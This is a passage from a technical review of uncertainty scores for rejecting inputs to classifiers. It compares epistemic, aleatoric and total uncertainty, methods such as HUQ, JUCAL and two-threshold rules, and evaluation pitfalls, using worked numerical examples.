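An epistemic score can work as well as total uncertainty for rejecting inputs if the builder deploys only one member of an ensemble and uses the others to check it. Schweighofer and colleagues measured the average KL divergence between the deployed network's prediction and those of the other members. Rejecting by this score gave an average accuracy of 88.23%. Adding the deployed network's own entropy, which turns the score into a total, gave 88.24%, while that entropy alone gave 87.50%. Mutual information, which describes the whole ensemble, gave 88.12%.

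### Why evidential networks seemed to predict errors better

Mucsányi and colleagues measured success on familiar ImageNet images in two ways, which favoured different methods. *Error prediction* uses the AUROC for ranking wrong predictions above correct ones. *Abstention* uses the accuracy on accepted images, averaged over all levels of coverage.

In error prediction, most methods scored within 0.014 of a plain network, and newer methods did no better than ensembles or dropout. The two evidential networks, the Posterior Network and the one by Sensoy and colleagues, did considerably better than the rest. But they classified less accurately, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy from all methods. In abstention, the evidential networks did worse than most other methods. Every method except Mahalanobis averaged above 0.91, and only a few beat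 the plain network.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, describe how such a reversal can happen. The AUROC for error prediction measures how well a method detects the classifier's own mistakes, so each classifier effectively gets a different test. A method that makes the classifier worse may add mistakes that are easy to detect and so raise its AUROC.

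Suppose two networks rank the same ten inputs in the same order, from least to most uncertain. The first network misclassifies the fifth and eighth inputs, and the second misclassifies the fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for error prediction | 0.625 | 0.917 |
| Accuracy at 80% coverage | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy at 90% coverage | 78% | 67% |
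| Accuracy at full coverage | 80% | 60% |

The second network has a much higher AUROC only because its two extra mistakes are on the inputs it is least certain about. It is never more accurate than the first at the same coverage, so a builder has no reason to prefer it. Comparing the uncertainty components of a single model avoids this problem, because the predictions and mistakes are the same for every score.

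The abstention results don't show how well the standard components work, because Mucsányi and colleagues again reported only the best score for each method. A builder who wants to use the two parts of the entropy split should test them directly, since the shallow ensemble lost its lead in detecting corrupted images when it was limited to those parts. The test should preferably use the data the classifier will be used on, because the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation below 0.5 on nine of the benchmark's thirteen tasks.

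### When some errors matter more

Mutual information beat entropy by a wide margin in a medical experiment where one kind of error mattered most. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, trained a Bayesian network to grade diabetic eye disease from a pool of 39,970 retinal photographs. Two of the four grades are critical, meaning they need treatment. The main measure was the share of accepted photographs with critical grades that the network wrongly placed in a safe grade.

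Toure and Stephens also divided the epistemic uncertainty among the classes. If $\mu_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ across the sampled networks and $\sigma_k^2$ is its variance, the score of that class is

$$C_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k}.$$

The formula comes from approximating the entropy near the averaged prediction with a quadratic. The entropy has curvature $-1/p_k$ in the direction of class $k$ and no cross terms between classes, so the approximation splits into one term per class. These terms add up to roughly the mutual information. For two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the terms are 0.015 and 0.045 nats, which sum to 0.060, while the exact mutual information is 0.063.

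Dividing by $\mu_k$ matters for rare classes. A probability that averages 0.06 can't vary as much as one that averages 0.5, so raw variance understates disagreement about a rare disease. If two classes have the same variance but average probabilities of 0.06 and 0.6, the rarer one gets ten times the score.

The table gives the share of missed cases among accepted photographs with a critical grade.

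| Score used for rejection | Average over all coverage levels | At 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the highest averaged probability | 0.639 | 0.439 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.604 | 0.401 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.339 |
| Larger $C_k$ of the two critical grades | 0.285 | 0.302 |

The first two scores are totals, and both did worse than mutual information. For both, the average share of missed cases over all coverage levels is much higher than the share at 80% coverage, so rejecting more photographs must at some point have raised that share. The share can rise even when the number of missed cases falls. Suppose the network misses 40 of 100 critical cases, and the rule rejects 10 of the missed cases and 50 of the correctly graded ones. Of the 40 cases it accepts, 30 are missed, so the share rises from 40% to 75%. The network apparently assigned quite high confidence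 to many of the diseased eyes it graded as safe.

These results don't contradict the theory that favours total uncertainty, because neither total matches the goal. If a missed disease is the only costly error, the expected cost of calling an eye safe is the averaged probability that it has a critical grade. Consider two photographs with these averaged probabilities:

| | Grade 0 (safe) | Grade 1 (safe) | Critical grades | Entropy (bits) |
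|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.22 |
| Second photograph | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Entropy rejects the first photograph sooner, although the chance of missing a disease is four times as high for the second. (For simplicity, the second row puts all the critical probability on one grade.) The ten scores that Toure and Stephens compared did not include the probability of a critical grade. Their experiment therefore shows that $C_k$ is better than a total that ignores the unequal costs, but not whether it is better than a total that includes them.

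The ranking of scores also depends on how the builder obtains the second-order distribution. When Toure and Stephens used Monte Carlo dropout instead of their Bayesian network, the larger critical $C_k$ averaged 0.419, almost the same as mutual information at 0.425. The best score, at 0.197, was one that responds when probability moves between a safe and a critical grade from one sample to the next. It also did best with an ensemble of five. A builder should therefore repeat the comparison after changing the method, even if the task stays the same.

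### Conflicting results on novel inputs

Researchers disagree most about how well mutual information detects novel inputs. Hofman and colleagues concluded that it performs best, whereas Schweighofer and colleagues found that total uncertainty did better. Much of the conflict comes from the different scores they compared.

Besides their CIFAR-10 experiments, Hofman and colleagues used pretrained networks for ImageNet and for Food101, a set of food photographs. They combined these with dropout and the Laplace approximation and tested them on several sets of novel images. Mutual information had the highest AUROC in all 23 combinations of training data, novel data and method. Some gaps were very large. With ImageNet as the training data and house numbers as the novel data, dropout reached an AUROC of 0.969 with mutual information and 0.580 with the Brier version of the epistemic part.

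But like the CIFAR-10 experiments, these tests compared only epistemic scores, so they leave open whether any of them beats the total.

Schweighofer and colleagues did include the total and aleatoric scores. They trained ensembles on each of their four image datasets and tested them on the other three and on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, which made 16 pairs of familiar and novel data. On average, total uncertainty detected the novel images best. An epistemic score did best on only one pair, with Tiny-ImageNet as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel. Epistemic scores also never beat the best total and aleatoric scores with dropout or the Laplace approximation. Xia and Bouganis similarly found that entropy clearly beat mutual information on larger photographs.

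Toure and Stephens's experiments suggest the opposite, and here the difference in scores explains less of the result. They compared mutual information with the ordinary confidence score, which measures total uncertainty under zero-one loss. One network, trained to classify clothing from Fashion-MNIST, had to detect images of Japanese characters. Another, trained to predict deaths among intensive-care patients, had to detect newborns.

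| Score | Clothing, then characters | Intensive care, then newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.665 | 0.688 |
| Mutual information | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Sum of all $C_k$ | 0.735 | 0.815 |

(The sum of the $C_k$ was only slightly better than mutual information, and with an ensemble on the hospital data the two were practically equal, at 0.753 and 0.752.)

The results may disagree because the familiar data differ in how much ambiguity they contain, which is the explanation Mukhoti and colleagues gave for their CIFAR-10 results. Suppose every novel input has a total uncertainty of 0.8 bits, half of it epistemic. Clear familiar inputs have 0.1 bits, and ambiguous ones have 1 bit, nearly all of it aleatoric. Total uncertainty then ranks novel inputs above the clear inputs but below the ambiguous ones, so its AUROC equals the share of familiar inputs that are clear. If 2% of familiar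 inputs are ambiguous, the AUROC is 0.98, and separating the two components can hardly improve it. If 40% are ambiguous, the AUROC is 0.60, while mutual information still separates the novel inputs perfectly.

Schweighofer and colleagues similarly suggest that low noise in their datasets may explain why aleatoric scores did well. The hospital data are probably much noisier, since 44 measurements can't determine which patients will die. However, nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the amount of ambiguity in these experiments.

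The quality of the second-order distribution is another possible explanation. Toure and Stephens mostly trained Bayesian networks from scratch. When they added label noise to the training data of these networks, the relative change in mutual information, up or down, was at most 4% of the relative change in the aleatoric estimate. When they instead put a Bayesian last layer on a frozen pretrained network, the figure was between 74% and 183%. Mutual information that responds this strongly to label noise has little advantage over total uncertainty.

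The kind of shift also matters. When Schweighofer and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble's epistemic scores detected moderate corruption better than total uncertainty did, and the two performed about equally at the highest severity. With the Laplace approximation, total uncertainty was better at every severity.

In one of their tests with adversarial images, which an attacker changes slightly to fool a network, epistemic scores were again the best. The attack had made the targeted network very confident in its wrong answer, so its entropy was lower for adversarial images than for the originals, but the other ensemble members were less affected and disagreed with it. Total uncertainty did better against a weaker attack that did not produce such confidence.

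All these detection tests count a familiar image as one the rule should accept, even if the classifier gets it wrong. The accuracy under random rejection implies that the ensembles of Schweighofer and colleagues misclassified about 17% of the familiar images. Giving those images high uncertainty lowers a score's AUROC for novelty, although a user would want the rule to reject them. A practical test of a score should therefore include both novel images and misclassified familiar ones as inputs to reject.

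### Both kinds of failure in one test

Jaeger and colleagues argued for such tests. They define a failure as a wrong prediction, whatever caused it, and average the error rate on accepted inputs over all thresholds. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. If it correctly labels an ape of a breed it has never seen, accepting the image would count as a mistake in a novelty test but not in a test of failures.

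Their study covered medical images, wildlife photographs and standard benchmarks, and tested corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. It included three scores from Monte Carlo dropout with 50 samples: the highest averaged probability, the entropy of the averaged prediction and the average entropy. The first two measure total uncertainty and the third measures the aleatoric part. None isolates the epistemic part, so the results can't show how that part compares with the total. The best method overall was the highest softmax probability of an ordinary network, which requires no sampling and no separation of the two kinds of uncertainty. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) applied the same protocol and the same three dropout scores to medical images.

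Even this study did not combine every kind of failure in one test. When Jaeger and colleagues tested new classes, they removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that the result would reflect how well each score detected the new classes. A deployed rule has to handle new classes and misclassified familiar images at the same time.

Mucsányi and colleagues later repeated their error-prediction test on a mixture of clean and corrupted images. The evidential networks again had the best AUROC, though the caution about their lower accuracy still applies. On ImageNet, the classifier's accuracy fell below 25% as the corruption became more severe, but the AUROC of ordinary uncertainty scores for finding its errors stayed almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis method. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and AUROC fell together. Corrupted images still have a correct label among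 the known classes, so these results provide little evidence about inputs such as the shoe.

For the AUROC, a builder can predict the result of a mixed test from two separate ones. Let $q$ be the share of novel inputs among all the inputs that the rule should reject, with the rest being errors on familiar inputs. If both separate tests compare these inputs with correctly classified familiar ones, then

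$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{mixed}} = (1-q)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{errors}} + q\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{novel}} .$$

This holds because the AUROC is an average over the inputs that should be rejected, so a score with a higher AUROC on both separate tests also has a higher AUROC on any mixture of them. In the image experiments of Schweighofer and colleagues, total uncertainty did better than mutual information on errors and, on average, on novel images, so it would probably also do better on a mixed test with similar data.

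If each score wins one test, the answer depends on $q$. Suppose total uncertainty has an AUROC of 0.90 for errors and 0.80 for novel inputs, while mutual information has 0.86 and 0.83. Mutual information wins the mixed test only if

$$0.03\,q > 0.04\,(1-q),$$

which means that more than 57% of the inputs to reject must be novel. A builder who doesn't know how often novel inputs will arrive can calculate this break-even share and judge whether the real share is likely to be higher.

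## Combining the two signals in one rule

A builder who can't predict whether mistakes on familiar inputs or novel inputs will be more common can use two scores at once. There are three common ways to do so. Let $u_a$ and $u_e$ be an input's aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and let $R_a$ and $R_e$ be their ranks, meaning the share of held-out familiar inputs with a lower estimate. The rule accepts the input if

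- two thresholds: $u_a \le t_a$ and $u_e \le t_e$
- weighted sum: $w_a u_a + w_e u_e \le t$
- mix of ranks: $\alpha R_a + (1-\alpha) R_e \le t$

On a graph of $u_a$ against $u_e$, two thresholds accept every input inside a rectangle, and a weighted sum accepts every input below a sloping line. A mix of ranks has a curved boundary that depends on the held-out inputs. DDU applies two thresholds, and the order in which it applies them affects only whether it labels a rejected input novel or ambiguous.

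The three rules can reject different inputs even when they reject the same number. Suppose each must reject two of the following four images. The odd digit is somewhat smudged, and its handwriting is unusual. The sum and the mix weight the two estimates equally.

| Image | $u_a$ (bits) | $u_e$ (bits) | Sum | $R_a$ | $R_e$ | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
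| Odd digit | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Smudged digit | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Shoe | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Thresholds of 0.7 for $u_a$ and 0.5 for $u_e$ reject the smudged digit and the shoe. The sum rejects the shoe and the odd digit. The mix of ranks rejects the odd digit and the smudged digit but accepts the shoe.

The rule accepts the shoe because ranks can't exceed 1. The shoe's epistemic estimate is higher than that of every held-out image, so its epistemic rank is 1, and it would still be 1 if the estimate were a thousand times higher. Averaging that with its aleatoric rank of 0 puts the shoe in the middle of the range. Using a separate threshold for each estimate avoids this problem, since a low aleatoric estimate can't offset a high epistemic one. This suits novel inputs, because a low aleatoric estimate means little for them.

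Ranks do solve the practical problem that the two estimates may have very different scales. The entropy of a ten-class prediction is at most about 3.3 bits, while DDU's log densities run into the hundreds or far beyond, so entropy would have almost no effect on an unweighted sum. Dividing each estimate by its standard deviation on held-out data also solves this problem and, unlike ranking, preserves how extreme an input is.

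Paplhám and colleagues proved that a weighted sum is the best form for the rule if both estimates are exact and the goal is to limit risk and regret. If the estimates are poor or some inputs have no correct label, the best form has to be found by experiment.

### Two flags on a thousand inputs

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs. 100 are novel, so any answer to them is a failure. The other 900 are familiar, and the classifier gets 800 of them right and 100 wrong. A novelty flag marks 80% of the novel inputs and 5% of the familiar ones, whether or not the classifier gets them right. An ambiguity flag marks 50% of the novel inputs, 50% of the familiar inputs the classifier gets wrong and 8% of those it gets right. The rule rejects any input with at least one flag.

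The result depends on how the flags overlap. If they are independent within each of the three groups, the rule accepts on average $800 \times 0.95 \times 0.92 = 699.2$ correct predictions, $100 \times 0.95 \times 0.5 = 47.5$ wrong predictions and $100 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 10$ novel inputs. If they overlap fully, every input with the rarer flag in its group also has the more common one, so the rarer flag adds no rejections.

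| Rule | Correct | Wrong | Novel | Coverage | Failures among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 800 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Novelty flag only | 760 | 95 | 20 | 87.5% | 13.1% |
| Ambiguity flag only | 736 | 50 | 50 | 83.6% | 12.0% |
| Either flag, independent | 699.2 | 47.5 | 10 | 75.7% | 7.6% |
| Either flag, full overlap | 736 | 50 | 20 | 80.6% | 8.7% |

The last column is not a fair ranking of the rules, because each has a different coverage. The independent flags do best there, and both combined rules do far better than the single flags, but a stricter threshold would lower the failure rate of the single flags too.

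To match the independent pair's coverage, the ambiguity flag would have to reject another 79.3 inputs, and 42.5 of those (54%) would have to be failures for it to match the pair's failure rate too. Of the 164 inputs it already rejects, 100 (61%) are failures. This share usually falls as the threshold becomes stricter, because the score has already picked out the failures that are easiest to detect. Whether it would fall below 54% depends on the score, so the gap between the flag's 12.0% failure rate and the pair's 7.6% could nearly disappear at equal coverage.

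The table also does not show that independent flags are better than overlapping ones. The independent flags reject 49.3 more inputs, of which only 12.5 are failures. If the builder tightened the overlapping flags until they rejected as many inputs, and more than about a quarter of the extra rejections were failures, the overlapping flags would have the lower failure rate. Even without that change, the overlapping flags are the better choice if rejecting an input is more than about a quarter as bad as making an error.

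### Mixing ranks for text

In *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) introduced HUQ, a hybrid score that combines an epistemic score and an aleatoric score by rank. They designed it for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where people often disagree about the label. They report that it outperformed the best existing uncertainty scores on toxicity detection and other ambiguous text tasks.

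Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to medical texts, for tasks such as predicting whether a patient would die and assigning diagnostic codes. They also proposed a variant, HUQ-2, that squares the ranks, which gives more weight to inputs that are extreme on one score. Ranks of 1 and 0 have the same mean as two ranks of 0.5, but the mean of their squares is 0.5 rather than 0.25. Squaring therefore makes it somewhat harder for a low aleatoric rank to hide a high epistemic one, as one did with the shoe.

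An independent test gives HUQ less support. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, trained a language model to distinguish simple sentences from complex ones in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. They then applied it to other sources, including a children's encyclopedia and simplified news in Spanish. Their version of HUQ ranked sentences by softmax confidence and by the Mahalanobis distance between their features and those of the training sentences, then combined the two ranks.

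HUQ was consistently good at ranking errors above correct predictions, but Khallaf and Sharoff judged plain Mahalanobis distance the most reliable score overall. HUQ also had much worse calibration, as expected of a score made of ranks, which average about 0.5 whether the classifier is right 60% or 95% of the time. For rejection, poor calibration matters only if the builder wants to use the score as a probability of error.

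Few users would accept a system that withholds half of its answers, so Khallaf and Sharoff also looked at rejection rates of 1% to 15%. No score was clearly the best on the original kind of text. Rejecting the 10% of sentences with the lowest softmax confidence raised the macro F1 score, an accuracy measure that counts both classes equally, from 0.81 to 0.85. On the other sources, the gains were smaller and less stable. Rejecting by distance sometimes lowered the F1 score there, although a distance score should be most useful on unfamiliar texts like these.

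Computing time is a smaller obstacle. HUQ took about 5.8 seconds for each portion of the test data, almost all of it to compute the distance. Softmax confidence took 1.6 seconds, and Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes took 21 seconds.

### Rescaling the parts of an ensemble

Another way to combine the two signals is to correct each part inside the ensemble, average the corrected predictions and then apply one threshold to the total. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, do this with two constants. If $f_m(x)$ are the class scores of member $m$ before the softmax and $\bar f(x)$ is their mean over the $M$ members, the corrected prediction is

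$$\bar p(x) = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\bar f(x) + c_2\,\big(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\big)}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant $c_1$ is a temperature. Values above 1 make every member less confident, which mainly raises the aleatoric part. The constant $c_2$ scales the differences between members, which mainly changes the epistemic part. JUCAL searches a grid of values for both constants and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on validation data.

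Suppose an ensemble of two members chooses between two classes, and let $z$ be a member's score for the first class minus its score for the second. On one input, both members have $z = 1$. On a second input, one member has $z = 0$ and the other has $z = 4$.

| | Members agree ($z = 1, 1$) | Members disagree ($z = 0, 4$) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability before correction | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$ | 0.73 | 0.56 |
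| With $c_1 = 0.8$ and $c_2 = 2$ | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Before the correction, a confidence-based rule rejects the input on which the members agree. Doubling the disagreement reverses the order of the two inputs. In the last row, an ensemble overstates aleatoric uncertainty and understates epistemic uncertainty, a case Heiss and colleagues also use as an illustration. The correction makes the ensemble more confident on one input and less confident on the other.

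The usual correction, a single temperature applied after averaging, can't do this. With two classes, it moves every prediction towards or away from 0.5 without changing their order, so a rule that rejects a fixed share of inputs rejects the same ones as before. (With more classes the order can change. At a low enough temperature, a prediction of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 becomes more confident than one of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which stays at 0.5.)

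Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models across six text-classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. JUCAL reduced the log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. On most of the datasets, it also lowered the error rate averaged over all levels of rejection, which applying a single temperature after averaging did not change. On most datasets and measures, ensembles of five corrected with JUCAL did better than ensembles of 50 with the usual correction, using about a tenth of the computation per prediction.

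It is less clear how much of this comes from balancing the two parts. Applying one temperature to each member before averaging is the same as JUCAL with $c_2$ fixed at 1, and this simpler correction also improved the ranking of inputs and the size of the prediction sets. The relevant comparison is how well JUCAL and this simpler version each detect errors. The AUROC that Heiss and colleagues report instead measures how well the predictions separate each class from the others.

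After the correction, the two parts roughly matched their names. With ten times as much training data, the epistemic part of the larger ensembles' uncertainty fell in all six tasks, while the aleatoric part showed no systematic trend.

JUCAL has two limits as a rejection rule. If all members make the same mistake, $c_2$ has no effect because there are no differences to stretch. The builder also fits $c_2$ on familiar data, so it reflects how informative disagreement is on familiar inputs. Disagreement may be more or less informative on novel ones.

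### Pairing softmax confidence with a novelty score

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of two thresholds on a mixture of misclassified and novel inputs, in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. Their rule accepts an image only if its softmax confidence and a separate novelty-detection score both pass their thresholds. The design is close to DDU's, although they do not describe the scores as aleatoric and epistemic.

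They measure success with the F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of accepted images that are familiar and correctly classified, with *recall*, the number of such images divided by all familiar ones. It works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct predictions accepted}}{\text{all inputs accepted} + \text{all familiar inputs}}.$$

In the example with 1,000 inputs, the novelty flag alone has an F1 score of 85.6 out of 100, and the ambiguity flag alone has 84.8. Using both flags gives 86.3 if they overlap fully but only 84.4 if they are independent, even though the independent flags had the lowest failure rate. F1 does not hold coverage constant, and it builds in its own weights for failures and lost answers, so a builder who weighs them differently may prefer another rule.

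Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them on a mix of CIFAR-100 test images and novel images. The near-novel images were small photographs from CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the far-novel ones were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. They paired softmax confidence with more than a dozen other scores and repeated the comparison on ImageNet.

| Best F1 | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
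|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence alone | 67.42 | 57.03 | 70.55 | 79.05 |
| Best single score | 67.42 | 58.03 | 70.55 | 79.37 |
| Softmax confidence and the best partner | 67.67 | 59.16 | 70.70 | 79.60 |

Adding a second threshold helped most with far-novel images on CIFAR-100, where it improved on softmax confidence alone by 2.13 points. Switching to a better single score would have achieved about half of that gain. In the other three columns, combining two scores beat the best single score by 0.15 to 0.25 points.

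The second score made more difference to the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, where every accepted novel image counts as an error. With far-novel images on CIFAR-100, this average fell from 36.8% with softmax confidence to 33.6% with the best single score and 31.3% with the best pair. With near-novel images, the corresponding figures were 20.3%, 19.8% and 19.6%. The best single score for near-novel images was a version of SIRC, Xia and Bouganis's method for combining softmax information with a measurement of the features, so one threshold on a good combined score did almost as well as two thresholds.

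### Why two thresholds can't lose on test data

These F1 values are the highest that any thresholds reach on the test set. In such a comparison, a pair of scores can never do worse than either score alone, because the search over pairs of thresholds includes every rule with one threshold. For example, setting the novelty threshold low enough to accept every input leaves a rule that uses only softmax confidence. The result holds even if the second score is useless, though Li and colleagues, who prove it, present it as an advantage of using two scores.

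A useless second score can appear to help. Suppose softmax confidence accepts ten images, one of them misclassified, and the second score is a random number. The misclassified image has a one in ten chance of getting the lowest number. If it does, some threshold removes only that image, and the pair looks better than softmax confidence alone. In the other nine cases, the search can leave the second threshold unused, so chance can only raise the result.

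The average over all levels of coverage has the same bias, because it uses the best pair of thresholds at each level. When Li and colleagues paired softmax confidence with itself, the measured average error still fell from 36.81% to 36.76% with far-novel images. This bias is tiny compared with the gains from the best pairs, but those gains also include the benefit of choosing the best of many partners after seeing the test results.

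One set of results conflicts with the proof. The rule treats both scores alike, so swapping their roles should make no difference. Yet when Li and colleagues combine softmax confidence with a novelty score called ViM and test on near-novel images, they report an F1 of 67.46 with ViM as the novelty score and 47.25 with ViM as the confidence score. The lower figure can't be the best over all thresholds, because softmax confidence alone reaches 67.42. It more likely comes from how they searched the thresholds than from novelty scores being poor at finding errors among familiar images, which is how they interpret it.

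Fixing the thresholds in advance makes the test fairer, and Li and colleagues did this once. They chose the thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 images, then applied them to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with MNIST digits. Their novelty score came from ReAct, which limits unusually strong activations inside the network before computing the score.

| F1 on the test images | Thresholds set beforehand | Best thresholds on the test images |
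|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

(The scores are low probably because MNIST contains many more images than the CIFAR-100 test set.)

The pair still beat ReAct in a test it could have lost, though its lead shrank from 1.6 points to 1.1. The choice of thresholds mattered more than the number of scores. The pair did 5.9 points worse when its thresholds were set on the wrong kind of novel image, a drop about five times as large as the gain from adding the second score. The second threshold also adds a source of error, because the builder needs examples of novel inputs to set it, and the inputs that arrive later may look quite different. These results cover only one pair of scores and one change of novel data, so they can't show how often the advantage would hold.

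Li and colleagues' training method also had a larger effect than the second score. It uses stronger image augmentation, an optimiser that favours stable solutions and an average of the network's weights over time, and it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%. With this network, softmax confidence alone had an F1 of 70.67 with near-novel images and 61.35 with far-novel ones, which is better than every pair of scores on the standard network. Adding the best second score raised these to 70.76 and 64.76, so a second score was still useful with the better classifier, at least for far-novel images.

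The pattern was different on ImageNet with DINOv3, a large pretrained network. After ordinary fine-tuning, adding ReAct raised the best F1 from 75.42 to 76.82 with near-novel images and from 84.38 to 85.33 with far-novel ones. The gain is therefore not always small with near-novel images, and results for older networks may not hold for newer ones.

### The Pareto gap

The experiments with softmax confidence and novelty scores show whether two signals catch more failures than one, but not how close they come to what perfect knowledge of both uncertainties would allow. Paplhám and colleagues measure this shortfall with the *Pareto gap*, using familiar images that many people have labelled.

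Each rule has a coverage, a risk and a regret. The rules that use the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with the best weights form a surface on which no rule can improve one of these three quantities without worsening another. The gap measures how far a method's own estimates fall short of that surface:

1. For 51 weights $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1, rank the test images by the true components and record the share of images rejected, the risk and the regret at every coverage. Divide risk and regret by their values at full coverage.
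2. Do the same for the method, using weighted sums of its two estimates. Divide each estimate by its standard deviation, and try 361 different weightings, including negative weights.
3. For each point on the ideal surface, find the nearest point that the method reaches, counting only the quantities in which the method is worse.
4. Average these distances and divide by the result for a random ordering. A gap of 0 is ideal, and 1 is no better than random.

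For example, suppose an ideal rule rejects 20% of the images and reduces risk to 0.5 and regret to 0.4 of their values at full coverage. If the method's nearest rule also rejects 20% but reduces both only to 0.8, the distance between the two rules is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$.

Most datasets can't be used to test whether a second estimate helps, because ranking their images by true risk gives nearly the same order as ranking them by true regret. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the rank correlation between the two is 0.99.

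The pig photographs and one of the tree collections are better test cases because their correlations, 0.50 and 0.52 for networks trained on the full distribution of votes, left room for the split to help. But for the median method, the best weighted sum had a gap only 4% smaller than the best single estimate on the pigs (0.40 versus roughly 0.42) and 9% smaller on the trees (0.28 versus roughly 0.31).

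Some methods gained more than the median. DDU, which computes its two estimates separately, reduced its gap by 7% on the pigs and 16% on the trees, compared with 4% and 13% for an ordinary ensemble. An ensemble whose members share most of their parameters had the largest reduction on the trees, 22%, and the smallest gap there, 0.19. On the pigs, every method ended 0.36 to 0.42 from the ideal. Because such different methods ended so close together, the obstacle is probably the quality of the estimates rather than the choice of weights for combining them.

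A large reduction doesn't necessarily mean a good rule. On CIFAR-10, the later version of the Posterior Network gained the most from combining its estimates, at 19%, but still had a gap of 0.28. Its epistemic estimate ordered the images worse than random, which left much to correct, and a negative weight may have helped by reversing that order. The evidential network gained only 2% but had by far the smallest gap, 0.06, because each of its estimates was already close to ideal.

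As with the F1 scores, the pair can't do worse than the best single estimate, because the search includes that estimate and chooses the weights and thresholds on the test images. The clearest reason for caution is the result on a small collection of MRI scans, where the pair reduced the gap by 25% to 52%. With only about 60 test images, a search over hundreds of weightings could find one that works by chance. The ranking of the methods by how well they identified regret also changed completely when Paplhám and colleagues repeated the training. On the pigs and trees, a builder who had to fix the weights beforehand should expect no more than the 4% and 9%, and probably less.

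## Responding differently to ambiguous and novel inputs

Adding a second score to a rejection rule usually catches only slightly more failures. But the comparisons that show this count every rejected input as the same loss, whereas most systems do something with the inputs they reject. A system that reads handwritten digits can ask the sender to rewrite a smudged digit, but that would not help if the input were an image of a shoe. When a system can respond in several ways, the cause of the uncertainty can matter even if it does not change which inputs the rule rejects.

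### The cost of confusing the two causes

Suppose an office uses a classifier to read digits, and every wrong answer costs 10. Asking the sender for a clearer image costs 2 and removes any ambiguity. Sending the image to a clerk costs 3. The clerk recognises every novel image but misreads 10% of smudged digits, which brings their average cost to 4. If the office asks for a clearer image of a shoe, it receives another image of a shoe and has to pay the clerk anyway, for a total of 5.

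| Response | Smudged digit | Shoe |
|---|---|---|
| Use the classifier's answer | 5 | 10 |
| Ask for a clearer image | 2 | 5 |
| Send to the clerk | 4 | 3 |

Asking and sending to the clerk both have a lower loss than using the classifier's answer, so the rule rejects both images even if it can't distinguish them. But the best response differs between the two images, and choosing the wrong one of these adds 2 to the loss for either image.

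Now suppose the rule rejects 70 smudged digits and 30 shoes. Asking about all of them costs 290, and sending all of them to the clerk costs 370. The right response for each costs 230. If the office identifies the cause correctly for a share $q$ of each kind, the cost is

$$230 + 200\,(1-q),$$

which is below 290 only if $q$ is above 0.7. When both mistakes cost the same, the office has to be right more often than it would be by always assuming the more common cause. At 85% it saves 30, or about a tenth of the cost. If 95% of the rejected inputs were smudged digits, even 90% accuracy would be worse than always asking.

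The requirement changes when one mistake is more serious. Suppose the classifier controls a machine that keeps running while it waits for a clearer image, so that treating a novel input as ambiguous adds 20 instead of 2. Sending everything to the clerk is now the cheapest uniform response, at 370. Let $m_a$ be the share of ambiguous inputs that the office mistakes for novel ones, and $m_n$ the share of novel inputs that it mistakes for ambiguous ones. Separate responses pay only if

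$$140\,m_a + 600\,m_n < 140.$$

If the two shares are equal, the office must identify the cause correctly more than 81% of the time. Even if it recognises every ambiguous input, it must miss no more than 23% of the novel ones.

The office can reduce the expensive mistakes by using the clerk whenever the cause of a rejection is in doubt. If a rejected input is novel with probability $p$, the clerk is the better choice when $20p > 2(1-p)$, which means $p > 1/11$. Aleatoric and epistemic estimates don't directly provide $p$, and comparing their sizes can go badly wrong. An evidential network with no evidence about the shoe still gives it more aleatoric than epistemic uncertainty, so the office would ask for a clearer image. A safer method is to collect rejected inputs of both kinds and fit $p$ to them.

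### Choosing which inputs to label

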